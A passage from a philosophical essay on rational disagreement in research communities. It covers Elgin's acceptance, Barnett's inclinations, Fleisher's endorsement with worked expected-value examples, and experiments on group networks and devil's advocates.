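Elgin supports the claim that belief is involuntary with an argument by Bernard Williams. If people could acquire a belief at will, they could acquire it whether or not it was true, and they would know this, so they could hardly regard it as a picture of how things are. Elgin adds the case of David Lewis, a philosopher who held that infinitely many possible worlds exist and are as real as ours. She considers him a far better philosopher than herself and can't refute him, but she can't believe his view, or even believe that it might be true. She therefore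 concludes that she has no duty to move toward it.

This excuse is available to a great many people. A naturalist of the 1860s who found Darwin's theory incredible could have said the same.

Norms probably also apply to some things people don't control. Elgin agrees that we can assess involuntary things, such as the weather. "It's a pity it rained on the parade" is a judgment that blames nobody, and "it's a pity that Jack suspended belief" could be another. But if we assess belief this way, calling a believer rational is like calling her smart, while calling an action rational evaluates what somebody did. Elgin finds it awkward to use one word for both. She suggests that rationality in belief may instead mean putting oneself in a position to respond well to evidence, for example through education.

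Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, gives a more direct answer. If a chess player ought to castle, the rules must allow it, but he may be unable to move the pieces, perhaps because he has had a stroke. Similarly, a man with overwhelming evidence that his wife is unfaithful ought, as far as the evidence goes, to believe it, even if he can't bring himself to.

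Bondy's *Epistemic Deontologism and Strong Doxastic Voluntarism* (2015) proposes that belief has active and passive aspects and that duties apply to the active ones. Blake Roeber's *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* challenges premise 2 itself, arguing that people can sometimes believe at will.

These replies are good enough to leave the debate about belief open. Christensen can state his view as a claim about which credence fits the evidence, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on whether anyone can change a credence by trying.

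But Elgin's proposal about acceptance doesn't depend on her argument about belief. Accepting a premise is something people do, so they can do it for reasons other than evidence that it is true. Soter similarly suggests, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, that apparent moral reasons to believe something against the evidence are really reasons to accept it. The same distinction applies to premise 3 of the argument for standing firm, the claim that a benefit to the community gives the individual a reason to stand firm. A benefit to paleontology isn't evidence about what happened to the Neanderthals, but it can be an excellent reason to keep using a disputed claim about them as a premise.

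Elgin thinks researchers often benefit from continuing to accept a claim that a peer rejects. She imagines two equally able paleontologists, Jack and Jill. Jack believes that the Neanderthals simply died out, and Jill believes that they have living descendants. If Jack suspends acceptance, he can use neither claim as a premise. Paleontologists also disagree about Neanderthal tools, communities, cognitive development and resistance to disease. If they all dropped every premise that a peer rejects, they would have very little left to reason with.

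The loss may be smaller than she suggests, because a paleontologist can still work out what would follow if Jack were right. But choosing where to dig means acting on one premise or another, and a field whose members act on different premises will test more of them.

Elgin limits this license to cases where the parties are expert enough for their opinions to be worth accepting and the evidence is equivocal. Kraay (2019), in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, defends her against seven objections. The strongest, he thinks, is that no researcher could foresee how her persistence would affect her colleagues, and their colleagues in turn, well enough to judge that it will help the field. Kraay replies that requiring such foresight demands too much of anyone. He thinks Elgin's view works better as a defense of a general rule that researchers may go on accepting disputed claims if a community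 that followed the rule could expect to learn more. Individual researchers would then not have to predict the effects of their own persistence, but someone would still have to show that the rule would help the community learn more.

### Inclination, speculation, hypothesis and opinion

Suppose Jill's study of the fossils makes her 70% confident that Neanderthals have living descendants, while Jack's study makes him 30% confident. They compare notes and both move to 50%. Jill no longer believes there are living descendants, but the fossils may still seem to her to suggest that there are.

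In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Zach Barnett calls what remains an *inclination*, a judgment based on a person's own assessment of the core evidence, here the fossils, setting aside what other people think. A student might get 3 as the answer to a problem but find 4 in the back of the book. If she checks her work, gets 3 again, and still concludes that the book is probably right, she believes the answer is 4 but has an inclination toward 3.

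An inclination is different from a belief about what the evidence supports, because the student thinks that the problem itself supports 4 and that she has made a mistake somewhere. Disagreement can still change an inclination. If Jack's opinion prompts Jill to check her measurements and she finds an error, her inclination will change, because her new judgment is based on the fossils and not on Jack's authority.

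Sanford Goldberg's *attitudinal speculation* requires more. By the definition Kraay quotes, someone who speculates that a claim is true considers it more likely than not, but thinks the total evidence doesn't justify belief. Jill is not speculating, because she is only at 50%. If Jack had started at 50% and they had both moved to 60%, she could have been speculating. Barnett thinks a person can have a view without thinking it more likely than not. He defends "one-boxing," one of the two standard answers to Newcomb's problem in decision theory, although he would probably bet on the other answer because so many philosophers he respects prefer it.

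Michele Palmira (2020) uses *hypothesis* to mean a leaning toward one answer to a question that a person is still investigating. Palmira distinguishes it from credence, belief and acceptance. Jill could therefore hypothesize that there are living descendants while her credence in that answer is 50%, as long as she treats the question as open.

Everett would say that Jill now believes two things in two different ways. He and his brother play a game in which they calculate square roots in their heads, and each wins about half the time. When their answers differ, he suspends judgment. He has also argued about philosophy for decades with a friend who seems equally good at it, and in those disagreements he keeps his own view.

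To explain the difference, Everett proposes two principles. Under the principle of *probability*, people should believe whatever is most likely on all their evidence, including the opinions of peers. Under the principle of *autonomy*, they should rely only on objective evidence and their own reasoning. He calls beliefs formed under the first principle *perceptions* and those formed under the second *opinions*. Jill's perception is that the chances are even, and her opinion is that there are descendants. She should go by her perception if she has to bet, and by her opinion when she develops and defends a theory.

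Everett's opinions are much like Barnett's inclinations, except that Everett counts them as beliefs. He must therefore allow that a person can rationally believe and not believe the same thing. Some of his reasons for calling them beliefs anyway are psychological. He says that most philosophers are poor actors, and that it is almost impossible to defend a theory through years of ridicule without thinking it is probably right. But he concedes that scientists in industry work on the projects they are given, whatever they think of the prospects.

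All of this leaves open what Jill accepts. She can plan her next dig on the premise that there are descendants, or on Jack's premise, which might make sense if nobody else were testing it. (Will Fleisher's *endorsement*, a resilient commitment to a theory during inquiry, likewise requires no belief in it.)

### How deference hides independent judgments

A group can lose the information in its members' inclinations when they report only what they believe after hearing from one another. In one of Barnett's examples, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient and reach conflicting diagnoses. One always suspends judgment when a colleague disagrees, and the other never does. If the patient hears only their final opinions, he will learn that one doctor is undecided and the other is sure. He may then go with the doctor who is sure, which counts that doctor's judgment twice.

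Barnett also describes a team of five who solve logic problems separately and decide by majority vote. The star player, Violet, is right 90% of the time and the others 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everybody votes for their own answer, the team is right about 93% of the time. If everybody copies Violet, it is right 90% of the time. With these figures, the team would do just as well if one player copied her, but if two did, its accuracy would fall to 90%, because Violet would control three of the five votes. A player who glimpses Violet's answer may therefore have reason to believe it and still vote for the one she worked out herself.

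Deference can reverse a conclusion, as in this example with a smaller group. Three researchers test whether a drug works, starting from a probability of 50%. Each researcher's analysis gives the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so each favorable result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 7/3 and each unfavorable one multiplies them by 3/7.

The first researcher finds that the drug works. The second finds that it doesn't, but defers to the first and reports that it does. The third also finds that it doesn't. If he treats the two reports as independent findings, he multiplies 7/3 by 7/3 by 3/7 and gets odds of 7 to 3 that the drug works, a probability of 70%. Because two of the three analyses were actually unfavorable, the probability should be 30%.

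| What the second researcher reports | How the third interprets it | Third researcher's credence that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | An independent finding | 70% |
| The drug works | A copy of the first report | 50% |
| 50%, after conciliating with the first | An inconclusive finding | 50% |
| Her own analysis was unfavorable | An independent finding | 30% |

If the third researcher now reports that the drug works, the group looks unanimous. An outsider who thinks all three reached this conclusion independently will be about 93% confident that it does. But a group that works this way always repeats the first researcher's answer, so it is right only 70% of the time. A majority vote on their separate findings would be right 78% of the time.

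The mistake is the same as in the marble game from Zollman's survey, where players announce colors without showing what they drew. Conciliation does less damage than deference, but the second researcher's unfavorable result is lost either way. She can prevent this without being steadfast if she reports both that her own analysis was unfavorable and that, after hearing her colleague's result, she puts the chance at 50%.

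Separate reports help only to the extent that people make different mistakes. Barnett points out that if Violet makes mistakes only on problems that a weaker teammate can't solve either, the teammate might as well copy her. Three researchers who use the same faulty test will agree for the wrong reason, however independently they work.

### Magnus on the costs of error

Magnus (2014), in *Science and Rationality for One and All*, also argues that the demands on individuals and communities need not conflict, but without separating belief from other attitudes. He worries that agnostic scientists might lack the vigor to pursue a research program properly, and he suspects that their agnosticism would not be genuine. Someone who has equipped a laboratory around a theory, and filled it with postdocs who presuppose that theory, may never have occasion to act on anything else. Magnus says this arguably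 amounts to believing the theory. So he grants that a community may need members with opposite beliefs, and asks whether they could all be rational.

His answer starts from William James's observation that gaining truths and avoiding errors are different goals. A person who suspends judgment can't be wrong, but gives up the chance of being right. The right balance depends on how much one values true beliefs and minds false ones.

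Magnus applies this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. An enthusiast can rationally believe that detectable aliens exist if she would value being right about this more than she would mind being wrong. A cynic with the opposite values can rationally believe that they don't. The community benefits from having both, since enthusiasts will search harder and cynics will scrutinize any alleged signal.

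Magnus limits the role of values. Wanting aliens to exist is no reason to believe in them, and scientists must be honest about anomalies and lack of progress. He also allows that individual rationality can still conflict with responsible membership of a research community. Somebody with sufficiently extreme values might even be rational in thinking today that the Sun goes around the Earth, but could not be a responsible member of the astronomical community.

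The argument depends on a sense of "belief" in which someone can believe a claim she thinks is probably false. Let a true belief have value *b*, a false one −*c*, and suspended judgment 0. Believing a claim with probability *p* is then better on average than suspending judgment if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* must be greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). For an enthusiast who values being right three times as much as she minds being wrong, the threshold is 25%. Suppose that she and the cynic have conciliated and both put the chance of detectable aliens at 40%. She may now believe in them while thinking that they probably don't exist. Whenever two people hold opposite beliefs but share a credence other than 50%, one of them believes something that both think is probably false.

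Everett, like many others, assumes that believing something involves thinking it at least probably true. If so, the enthusiast's attitude is better described as acceptance, and she and the cynic can work from opposite premises while agreeing on how likely it is that aliens exist. If they have different credences, their values don't explain why. Magnus suggests that people who value errors differently might not count as peers, which would remove the pressure to conciliate. But how much someone would mind being wrong about aliens doesn't obviously affect how well she can judge whether they exist.

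## Endorsement as commitment without belief

Acceptance lets a researcher use a premise she doubts, but it doesn't explain why she should keep defending that premise for years against equally able colleagues. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher tries to explain this with the case of Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth.

The moth's brilliant colors come from the fine structure of its wings, which polarizes light. Most of Ellie's colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that moths use the light patterns to signal to one another. Nobody has done behavioral studies of this yet, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely. She takes up the signaling theory anyway, because hardly anyone else is working on it. She gathers evidence for it, answers objections, and sometimes states in print that it is true. Away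 from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher thinks she is behaving as an excellent researcher should, and he calls her attitude to the signaling theory *endorsement*.

### Seven conditions

Fleisher describes endorsement by seven conditions. Believing a claim involves some of them, and so does accepting it in Cohen's sense.

| A researcher who endorses a claim | Does belief involve this? | Does acceptance involve this? |
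|---|---|---|
| 1. is disposed to assert it | Usually | Often |
| 2. thinks she is obliged to defend it | Not usually | Not necessarily |
| 3. uses it as a premise | Usually | Yes |
| 4. shapes her research program around it | Not usually | Not necessarily |
| 5. is resiliently committed to it | No | Not necessarily |
| 6. does not know that it is false | Yes | No |
| 7. aims to promote successful inquiry | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

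He first presented these as requirements. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher says only that endorsers typically meet them.

The biggest difference between endorsement and belief is that endorsement is more resilient. Someone who meets strong evidence against a theory she believes should stop believing it. Fleisher holds that nobody should believe a claim she thinks is more likely false than true, though she may still endorse it. He compares endorsing to guessing, since a guesser hopes to be right without much expecting to be. Conditions 2 and 4 also separate endorsement from belief, because most people who believe that a moth is toxic don't plan research around that fact or feel bound to defend it.

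Fleisher hasn't settled exactly which conditions separate endorsement from belief. *Endorsement and Assertion* lists the last five, and *How to Endorse Conciliationism* only the last three. Condition 6 fits badly in either list, because nobody who believes a claim knows that it is false.

That condition helps separate endorsement from acceptance. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics relies on a theory she knows is strictly false, so she accepts it without endorsing it. Condition 7 separates Ellie from the defense attorney who treats her client as innocent. The attorney may argue just as stubbornly, but she does so for her client, while Ellie argues to help her field find the truth. Fleisher now classifies endorsement as a provisional kind of acceptance governed mainly by epistemic norms.

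### Reasons that are not evidence

Fleisher calls a reason to think a claim is true an *intrinsic* epistemic reason. Evidence is the standard example. An *extrinsic* epistemic reason is a reason to think that endorsing the claim would help inquiry, in a way that meets the field's standards. He later renamed extrinsic reasons *inquisitive reasons*, and *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* divides them into two main groups.

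Some reasons to endorse a theory concern its promise. Most testable theories are false, so testability is hardly evidence that a theory is true. But it is a good reason to work on the theory, because the field will learn something from the test whatever the result. A useful analogy can also make a theory promising. John Dalton's followers pictured atoms as pieces of shot, and the picture suggested experiments in which chemists carefully weighed the ingredients of compounds.

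Other extrinsic reasons to endorse a theory concern the state of the field. Few people work on the signaling theory, so Ellie's work on it could make a large difference. This neglect is, if anything, evidence against the theory, since experts tend to avoid ideas they think are wrong. If a fact can count in favor of endorsing a theory and against believing it, endorsement and belief need different rules.

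### The value of an endorsement

To weigh both kinds of reason together, Fleisher uses the standard formula for expected value:

EV(*A*) = the sum, over every possible state of the world *S*, of P(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A* and *S*)

Here *A* is the act of endorsing a particular theory. P(*S* | *A*) is the researcher's credence that the world is in state *S*, given that she endorses the theory, and *u* measures how good the outcome would be for inquiry. She should endorse whichever theory has the highest expected value.

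Fleisher places five constraints on *u*. Three come from the philosopher Patrick Maher: endorsing a theory is at least as good if it is true as if it is false, more informative claims are at least as good to endorse as less informative ones, and endorsing a contradiction is never better than endorsing anything else. The fourth, taken from Strevens's Marge scheme, makes the value of an endorsement rise in proportion to how much the researcher's work adds to a project's chance of success. The fifth, *inertia*, makes a theory much more valuable to endorse once the researcher has endorsed it.

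Fleisher gives no figures, but we can calculate some using Kitcher-style success functions. Suppose Ellie is the tenth researcher in her field and the other nine work on the warning theory. She gives that theory a probability of 0.7 and the signaling theory 0.3, and exactly one of them is true. Each researcher working on the true theory reduces the remaining chance of failing to establish it by 30%, as in the earlier ten-researcher example.

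If the warning theory is true, the nine others will establish it with a probability of about 0.96, and Ellie's help would add only 1.21 percentage points. If the signaling theory is true, nobody else is working on it and she would add 30 points. She adds nothing by working on the false theory. With one unit of value for each percentage point, the results are:

| | Warning theory true (0.7) | Signaling theory true (0.3) | Expected value |
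|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the warning theory | 1.21 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Endorse the signaling theory | 0 | 30 | 9.00 |

Ellie should endorse the signaling theory, although she thinks it is probably false, because endorsing it has a much higher expected value. The expected values are the percentage points she would add to the field's overall chance of finding the answer.

Kitcher dismissed a similar idea as a trick of redefinition. Fleisher replies that he isn't just stipulating a new meaning for "rational," since a theory that connects individual and collective rationality can explain what good researchers do. The charge is also weaker against him because he keeps the usual standard for belief and applies the communal standard to endorsement, which is a different attitude.

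The fourth constraint still assumes much of what the calculation seems to prove. A researcher who cared only about endorsing the true theory would value both correct endorsements equally and choose the warning theory by 0.7 to 0.3. Fleisher excludes such a researcher by assuming that researchers want to contribute as much as they can.

Inertia is harder to defend. Suppose the signaling theory catches on until five people, including Ellie, work on each theory. As in the earlier example, a split of six and four would be better. Ellie's work adds about 2.2 points where she is and would add 3.5 if she moved, so she should move. But if her past endorsement has doubled the value of staying to 4.3, she stays. Fleisher wants researchers to persist because early counterevidence can mislead and changing programs takes time and resources. But that loss already lowers what Ellie could contribute elsewhere,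 so it doesn't justify an extra bonus for staying. He also sets no upper limit on the bonus, and a large enough one would keep Ellie from ever leaving a failed theory.

He offers the formula as a standard for evaluating scientists' choices, much as psychologists use ordinary decision theory to find where people's decisions go wrong. He doesn't expect scientists to do the calculations themselves.

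### Keeping the theory and lowering the credence

In the calculation, the benefit to the community affects only the values. Ellie's credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are inputs, and the result gives her no reason to change them. This answers the question about premise 3 of the argument for standing firm. A benefit to the community can be a reason for standing firm in what one endorses, but not for keeping a credence that a peer's disagreement has undermined.

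Fleisher illustrates endorsement without belief with Connie, a philosopher who defends conciliation as a general theory. Many able philosophers reject the theory, so under the theory she should become less confident in it, and her credence falls below 0.5. Critics say the theory therefore undermines itself, because anyone who adopts it will soon have to give it up. Fleisher answers that this follows only if people must abandon any theory they aren't justified in believing. Connie can lower her credence and continue to endorse the theory, because her work improves the division of labor and helps the field avoid agreeing too early. She can still conciliate over a restaurant bill, since her reasons for doing so don't depend on the general theory.

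For this to work, researchers must know one another's credences as well as their endorsements. Connie should respond to how confident her colleagues are, and she can't infer that from the positions they defend at conferences. Fleisher accepts that researchers would have to ask. If they didn't, a field of endorsers could go wrong in the same way as the drug researchers whose reports concealed their own findings.

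### Working for a theory one doubts

Ellie is imaginary, and real people may find it hard to spend years on a theory they think is probably false. Buckwalter argues in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* (2022) that belief guides and motivates research. Because the work is hard and risky, he would be surprised if people kept it up without typically believing their claims. Everett and Magnus had similar doubts.

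Fleisher's account allows for some of this. A researcher's excitement about a theory affects how much she will contribute, so it counts as an extrinsic reason, as does her inclination in Barnett's sense. Ellie would therefore do well to choose a neglected theory that appeals to her. Fleisher also expects that publicly committing to defend a theory will make her more motivated to pursue it. He thinks a researcher who merely pretended to hold the theory would lack this resilience, whereas an endorser wants the theory to succeed.

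His real examples give limited support. Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, has argued in papers and interviews that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he answered, "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10." Larson was committed to the theory without fully believing it, but he still thought it more likely true than false.

The other main example is Warren and Marshall's work on ulcers. For illustration, Fleisher suggests that a reasonable credence in about 1980 was 0.15 for the bacterial theory and 0.8 for the acid theory. These figures are a guess about what the field's evidence supported and don't measure what the two men believed. Fleisher allows that they may have had other evidence or weighed it differently, and Marshall, who drank a solution of bacteria to prove the theory, may well have believed it. Everett's industrial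 scientists, who work on the projects they are given, are better evidence that people can do serious work on ideas they doubt, though their employers pay them to do it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson raises a different objection, that endorsers are spineless. Suppose a philosopher tells a conference that a theory of justified belief is correct, then says over drinks that she is only about 40% confident in it. Jackson thinks a person with real convictions would defend them everywhere.

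Fleisher agrees that people can sometimes rationally believe controversial claims, and he says he knows that factory farming is wrong. For more doubtful theories, he argues that endorsement takes more courage than belief, because an endorser can carry on when the evidence turns against her theory, while a rational believer has to give up. On his account, intellectual courage means risking serious harm for the sake of knowledge when the expected benefit is large enough to justify the risk, so risking death to answer a trivia question would be reckless. When the evidence is against a theory, its probability alone can't justify the risk, and extrinsic reasons have to contribute. The same risk to a career could therefore be brave in a neglected field but reckless in a crowded one.

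This is a good answer to the charge of giving up too easily, and an honest estimate over drinks is useful to colleagues. But it matters whether the audience at the talk understood that the speaker was not stating her own beliefs.

### Asserting without believing

Fleisher thinks that researchers use assertions for two purposes. He imagines a biologist, Gerry, who makes three statements: if a test on ancient DNA gives a certain result, dogs were domesticated twice; she ran the test and got that result; and dogs were therefore domesticated twice. Her statement about the test result adds to the field's evidence. Colleagues will rely on it, so she has to meet a high standard, such as knowing that it is true. The other two statements take a side in an open debate, and Fleisher calls them *advocacy* assertions. Gerry may make these if she rationally endorses them.

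Advocacy assertions help the field by provoking argument. To assert something is to propose that everyone in the conversation take it as settled. Anyone who disagrees therefore has to object and, in a scientific discussion, give reasons.

Fleisher denies that this is dishonest. He argues that being sincere means not intending to deceive, and Gerry's colleagues know that people at conferences defend positions they may not believe. He adds that many sincere acts don't require belief. Someone who says "Go home!" is sincere if she wants the other person to leave, whether or not she believes they will.

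However, it would sound absurd, even at a biology conference, for Gerry to say, "Dogs were domesticated twice, but I don't believe it." Fleisher replies that the sentence sounds absurd in any setting because nobody could rationally believe the whole of it. He adds that saying it would weaken Gerry's advocacy, just as a lawyer would damage her case by telling the court that she didn't believe her client. The second reply is a problem for his defense of sincerity. Gerry would lose little by admitting her disbelief if her colleagues already understood that she might not believe the claim. So if the admission would hurt her, some of them were probably taking her assertion as a sign of belief. Fleisher suggests that the problem might fade if researchers came to understand endorsement better.

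Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2021 that scientists need not believe the conclusions they publish. One of their examples is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who published articles in 1907 and 1908 suggesting that gamma rays and X-rays may be, or even "almost surely" are, made of matter. In private letters, he called this only the best model then available and said he had "no right to claim more."

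Buckwalter reads the same letters as support for the opposite view. He defends a belief norm, under which authors should believe the central claims of their papers, and he thinks Bragg acknowledges it in the letters. Bragg also hedged his claims in at least some publications. But "almost surely" is a much stronger claim than "the best model available," so Bragg seems to have recognized something like the norm without always following it. As Buckwalter says, nobody has systematically investigated how many researchers accept such a norm.

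Buckwalter defends the norm that authors should believe the claims they publish. He argues that belief responds to evidence, so claims that authors believe are somewhat more likely to be true. The norm also encourages authors to weaken a claim until it matches their evidence, and it helps readers trust the many parts of a study they can't check. He thinks people can still publish on doubtful ideas under this norm. Someone who is undecided about whether we live in a computer simulation, for example, can write that the chances are about even. Large collaborations are harder, because thousands of authors may not all believe the main result. Buckwalter suggests weakening the claim until they do, or treating the belief as the group's, and he allows that some exceptions may be harmless.

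Ellie could follow this norm and keep working on her moths. She could publish her observations, explain how the signaling theory would account for them, and say that the theory deserves more tests, all without asserting anything she doesn't believe. The field would still get her experiments, which were her whole contribution in the worked example, and would lose only the extra debate that a flat assertion might provoke. Fleisher values that debate highly, but he concedes that outsiders may mistake advocacy for belief, and he wants researchers to explain the difference to them. The case for pursuing a theory one doesn't believe is therefore stronger than the case for asserting it.

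### Which theories a researcher may endorse

Fleisher allows researchers to endorse theories they think are probably false, but he relies on condition 6 to keep them from endorsing just anything. He says a researcher can't appropriately endorse racist pseudoscience or the claim that humans aren't changing the climate, because we know these are false. Moral reasons can also rule out an endorsement, whatever its value to inquiry.

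As worded, the condition is too weak, because it requires only that the endorser herself not know that the theory is false. On the usual view, knowledge requires belief, so a climate denier who refuses to believe the evidence meets the condition. Requiring instead that the field not know that the theory is false would exclude him. But then the majority would help decide which dissent is legitimate, and the majority can think it knows something it doesn't.

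The formula doesn't exclude very unlikely theories either. Suppose twenty people are working on a theory with a probability of 0.999 and nobody is working on its rival, which has a probability of 0.001. If each person contributes as in Ellie's case, a newcomer would add about 0.024 percentage points to the field's chance of success by joining the twenty, but about 0.03 by working on the rival. Almost any other neglected question would still be a better use of her time.

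Fleisher also limits endorsement to research. He says nobody should base public policy advice, bridges or buildings on a theory they merely endorse. This limit would stop a denier from advising a government, but not from publishing papers that other people use to advise one.

### Sandwiches and grants

The last objection is that extrinsic reasons are really practical. Suppose Sammy must choose between two equally good theories, and the laboratory working on one of them is next to an excellent sandwich shop. He works slightly better after a good lunch, so choosing that theory would slightly help inquiry. It still seems wrong to call the sandwiches an epistemic reason.

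Fleisher answers by comparing inquiry to chess. A grieving player moves his queen to a vulnerable square, counting on a sympathetic friend not to take it. The move helps him win, but it isn't good chess, because winning sympathy isn't part of the game. Likewise, eating lunch isn't part of inquiry. But the number of people working on a theory is relevant to whether it is a good choice for research, because science is cooperative.

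One of Fleisher's own examples is hard to reconcile with this. An atheist scientist can get a grant only if he sincerely believes in God, and the money would let him discover many truths. Fleisher agrees that it would be irrational to believe in God for this reason, but says it might be rational to endorse theism. A funder's religious demands seem much more like Sammy's sandwiches than like the neglect of a promising theory. And unless theology is his field, the scientist would be endorsing a claim unrelated to his research.

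A reviewer suggested that Fleisher could simply call all extrinsic reasons practical. Fleisher admits that the reasons would then function in much the same way, but he prefers to call them epistemic because someone who wanted only to know the truth would care about them and not about fame or a patent. That difference in motive is real, but under either label, the shortage of people working on the signaling theory gives Ellie a reason to study it without giving her a reason to raise her credence above 0.3.

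## Evidence from experiments and from the history of science

Ellie's work on the neglected signaling theory helps her field only if real groups drop good ideas too early, as simulated groups do, and her public defense of the theory helps only if it makes her colleagues think harder. Psychologists have tested both assumptions in small groups. Research programs can take decades, and publication records and past disputes offer some evidence about what happens over that time.

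### Networks of people

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding position. Players shared what they found through networks that differed in *efficiency*, which is high when information takes few steps to get from one member to another. The efficient networks did better, even though the map had several peaks and a group could settle on a mediocre one. Theorists had expected slow networks to do better on such problems.

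Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result from 144 students in Montpellier, who played in 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for a virtual virus, using three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures yielded a new ingredient, one opening path A and the other path B. Each new ingredient allowed better mixtures and led to further ingredients. After three discoveries on either path, players could get further only by combining the third ingredient from A with the third from B.

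After every attempt, players in half the groups saw what all five others had made. In the other half, players worked in pairs, saw only their partner's mixtures for the first 36 attempts, and then made short visits to other pairs. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both ingredients they needed to combine, and none of the 12 fully connected groups did. If connections made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 200 experiments.

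The fully connected groups led early on but then got stuck. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group was soon following the same path. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

Derex and Boyd think the tasks explain why their result differs from Mason and Watts's. On the map, a player could move to any position at any time, so one lucky jump could get a group off a mediocre peak. In the remedy game, a player far along path A had to go back to poor mixtures to start on path B. Sparse connections therefore seem to help when switching sets people back, as it probably does in most research programs. But the remedy game also required both paths, whereas doctors choosing between two treatments usually need to find out only which is better.

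In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) gave 180 data scientists a task closer to research. Participants had to choose which variables to include in a statistical model, for example one that predicted a company's weekly sales. In each of eight trials, two groups of 10 or 20 people worked on the same problem for 15 rounds. In one group, everyone was linked to everyone else, and in the other, each person saw only four neighbors' solutions.

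The sparsely linked groups won all eight trials, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. Their best solutions were 20% better on average. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully linked groups never did. The fully linked groups' average solution was 69% better after the first round, because 64% of their members immediately copied the best one available. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the sparsely linked groups started from more varied places and found 36% more solutions.

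However, the software made participants behave much like simulated researchers. Participants could only add or remove one variable at a time, and the software reversed any change that made the model worse. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to represent fields with strong pressure for constant improvement. They also showed members of the fully linked groups a leaderboard with the group's four best solutions. This kept the amount of information equal but pointed everyone toward the same few solutions, so the ranking may have hurt performance as much as the number of links did.

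People don't always copy when they can. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, find mixed experimental support for transient diversity. They point out that people in Mason and Watts's well-connected groups kept trying different things. They also describe an experiment by Shore, Bernstein and Lazer in which players noticed what their neighbors were doing and avoided repeating it. This resembles how Kitcher's chemists choose a less crowded method, and it doesn't require anyone to be stubborn.

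The difficulty of the problem matters too. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' scores. A fully connected network worked best when there was one good solution. When the scores had several peaks, a network with mostly local links and a few distant ones worked best.

Simulations suggest that how people use their links also matters. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that groups do better in sparse networks when people copy the best performer they can see, and in dense networks when they copy the most common solution. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, compared simulated problem-solvers who copied a neighbor's solution with ones who asked the neighbor how to improve their own.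 Groups that only copied did better arranged in a line than fully connected, while groups that only asked for advice did better fully connected. If real scientists are similar, a researcher can stay in close touch with her whole field and keep her own approach, as long as she asks colleagues to help improve it.

The experiments support premise 1 of the argument for standing firm, the premise that communities learn better when members pursue rival approaches for long enough. But they support it mainly for problems where copying is easy and switching back is hard. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism in Zollman's models, in which researchers abandon a good approach because of an unlucky result. This could not happen in the remedy game or the modeling contest, because each solution had a fixed score.

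### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A group that lacks dissenters can appoint one. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of "devil's advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether appointed critics affect a group the same way sincere ones do.

Nemeth describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favored a low sum. The messages they saw were preprogrammed, so that each participant seemed to have two allies and, in some groups, one opponent who wanted a high sum. The opponent always made the same arguments, but some participants thought the opponent was sincere, and others thought the opponent was playing devil's advocate at the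 experimenter's request. When participants later listed their thoughts, those who had faced a sincere opponent had considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had thought of more support for their own position.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew she believed what she was saying. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections each time, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

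| What participants thought the dissenter believed | Had the experimenter asked her to dissent? | Did participants propose more and better solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| What she was arguing | No | Yes |
| What she was arguing | Yes | No |
| The opposite | Yes | No |
| They didn't know | Yes | No |

A dissenter had no measurable effect once the experimenter had asked her to play the part, even though everyone thought she believed what she was arguing. The dissenter who did have an effect was reading from a script, so actual belief wasn't necessary. It seems to have mattered that listeners thought she believed her arguments and had chosen to make them. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change her mind.

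This is awkward for Fleisher's defense of endorsement. Nobody assigned Ellie the signaling theory, so she is not a devil's advocate in Nemeth's sense, but colleagues who know she doubts it won't see her as a sincere believer either. Nemeth and colleagues did not test a dissenter who volunteers to defend a view she is known to doubt. If people discount such a dissenter too, Ellie can provoke the debate that Fleisher values only by letting her colleagues think she believes the theory.

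However, the experiments measured participants' thoughts and proposals, not whether a group found the truth. They also concern discussion, but researchers can also run studies. If Ellie studies how moths behave, her colleagues' opinion of her sincerity won't affect what the moths do.

Other psychologists have found that appointed critics do some good. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate made groups less likely to look only for information that supported their preferred option, although real disagreement helped more. Their genuine dissenters actually preferred a different option, so the comparison is more realistic than one between scripts. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied groups of three dividing money between two alternatives. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's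 advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course. An appointed critic may therefore be a useful addition to real disagreement, but is probably a poor substitute when everybody already agrees.

### What publication records show

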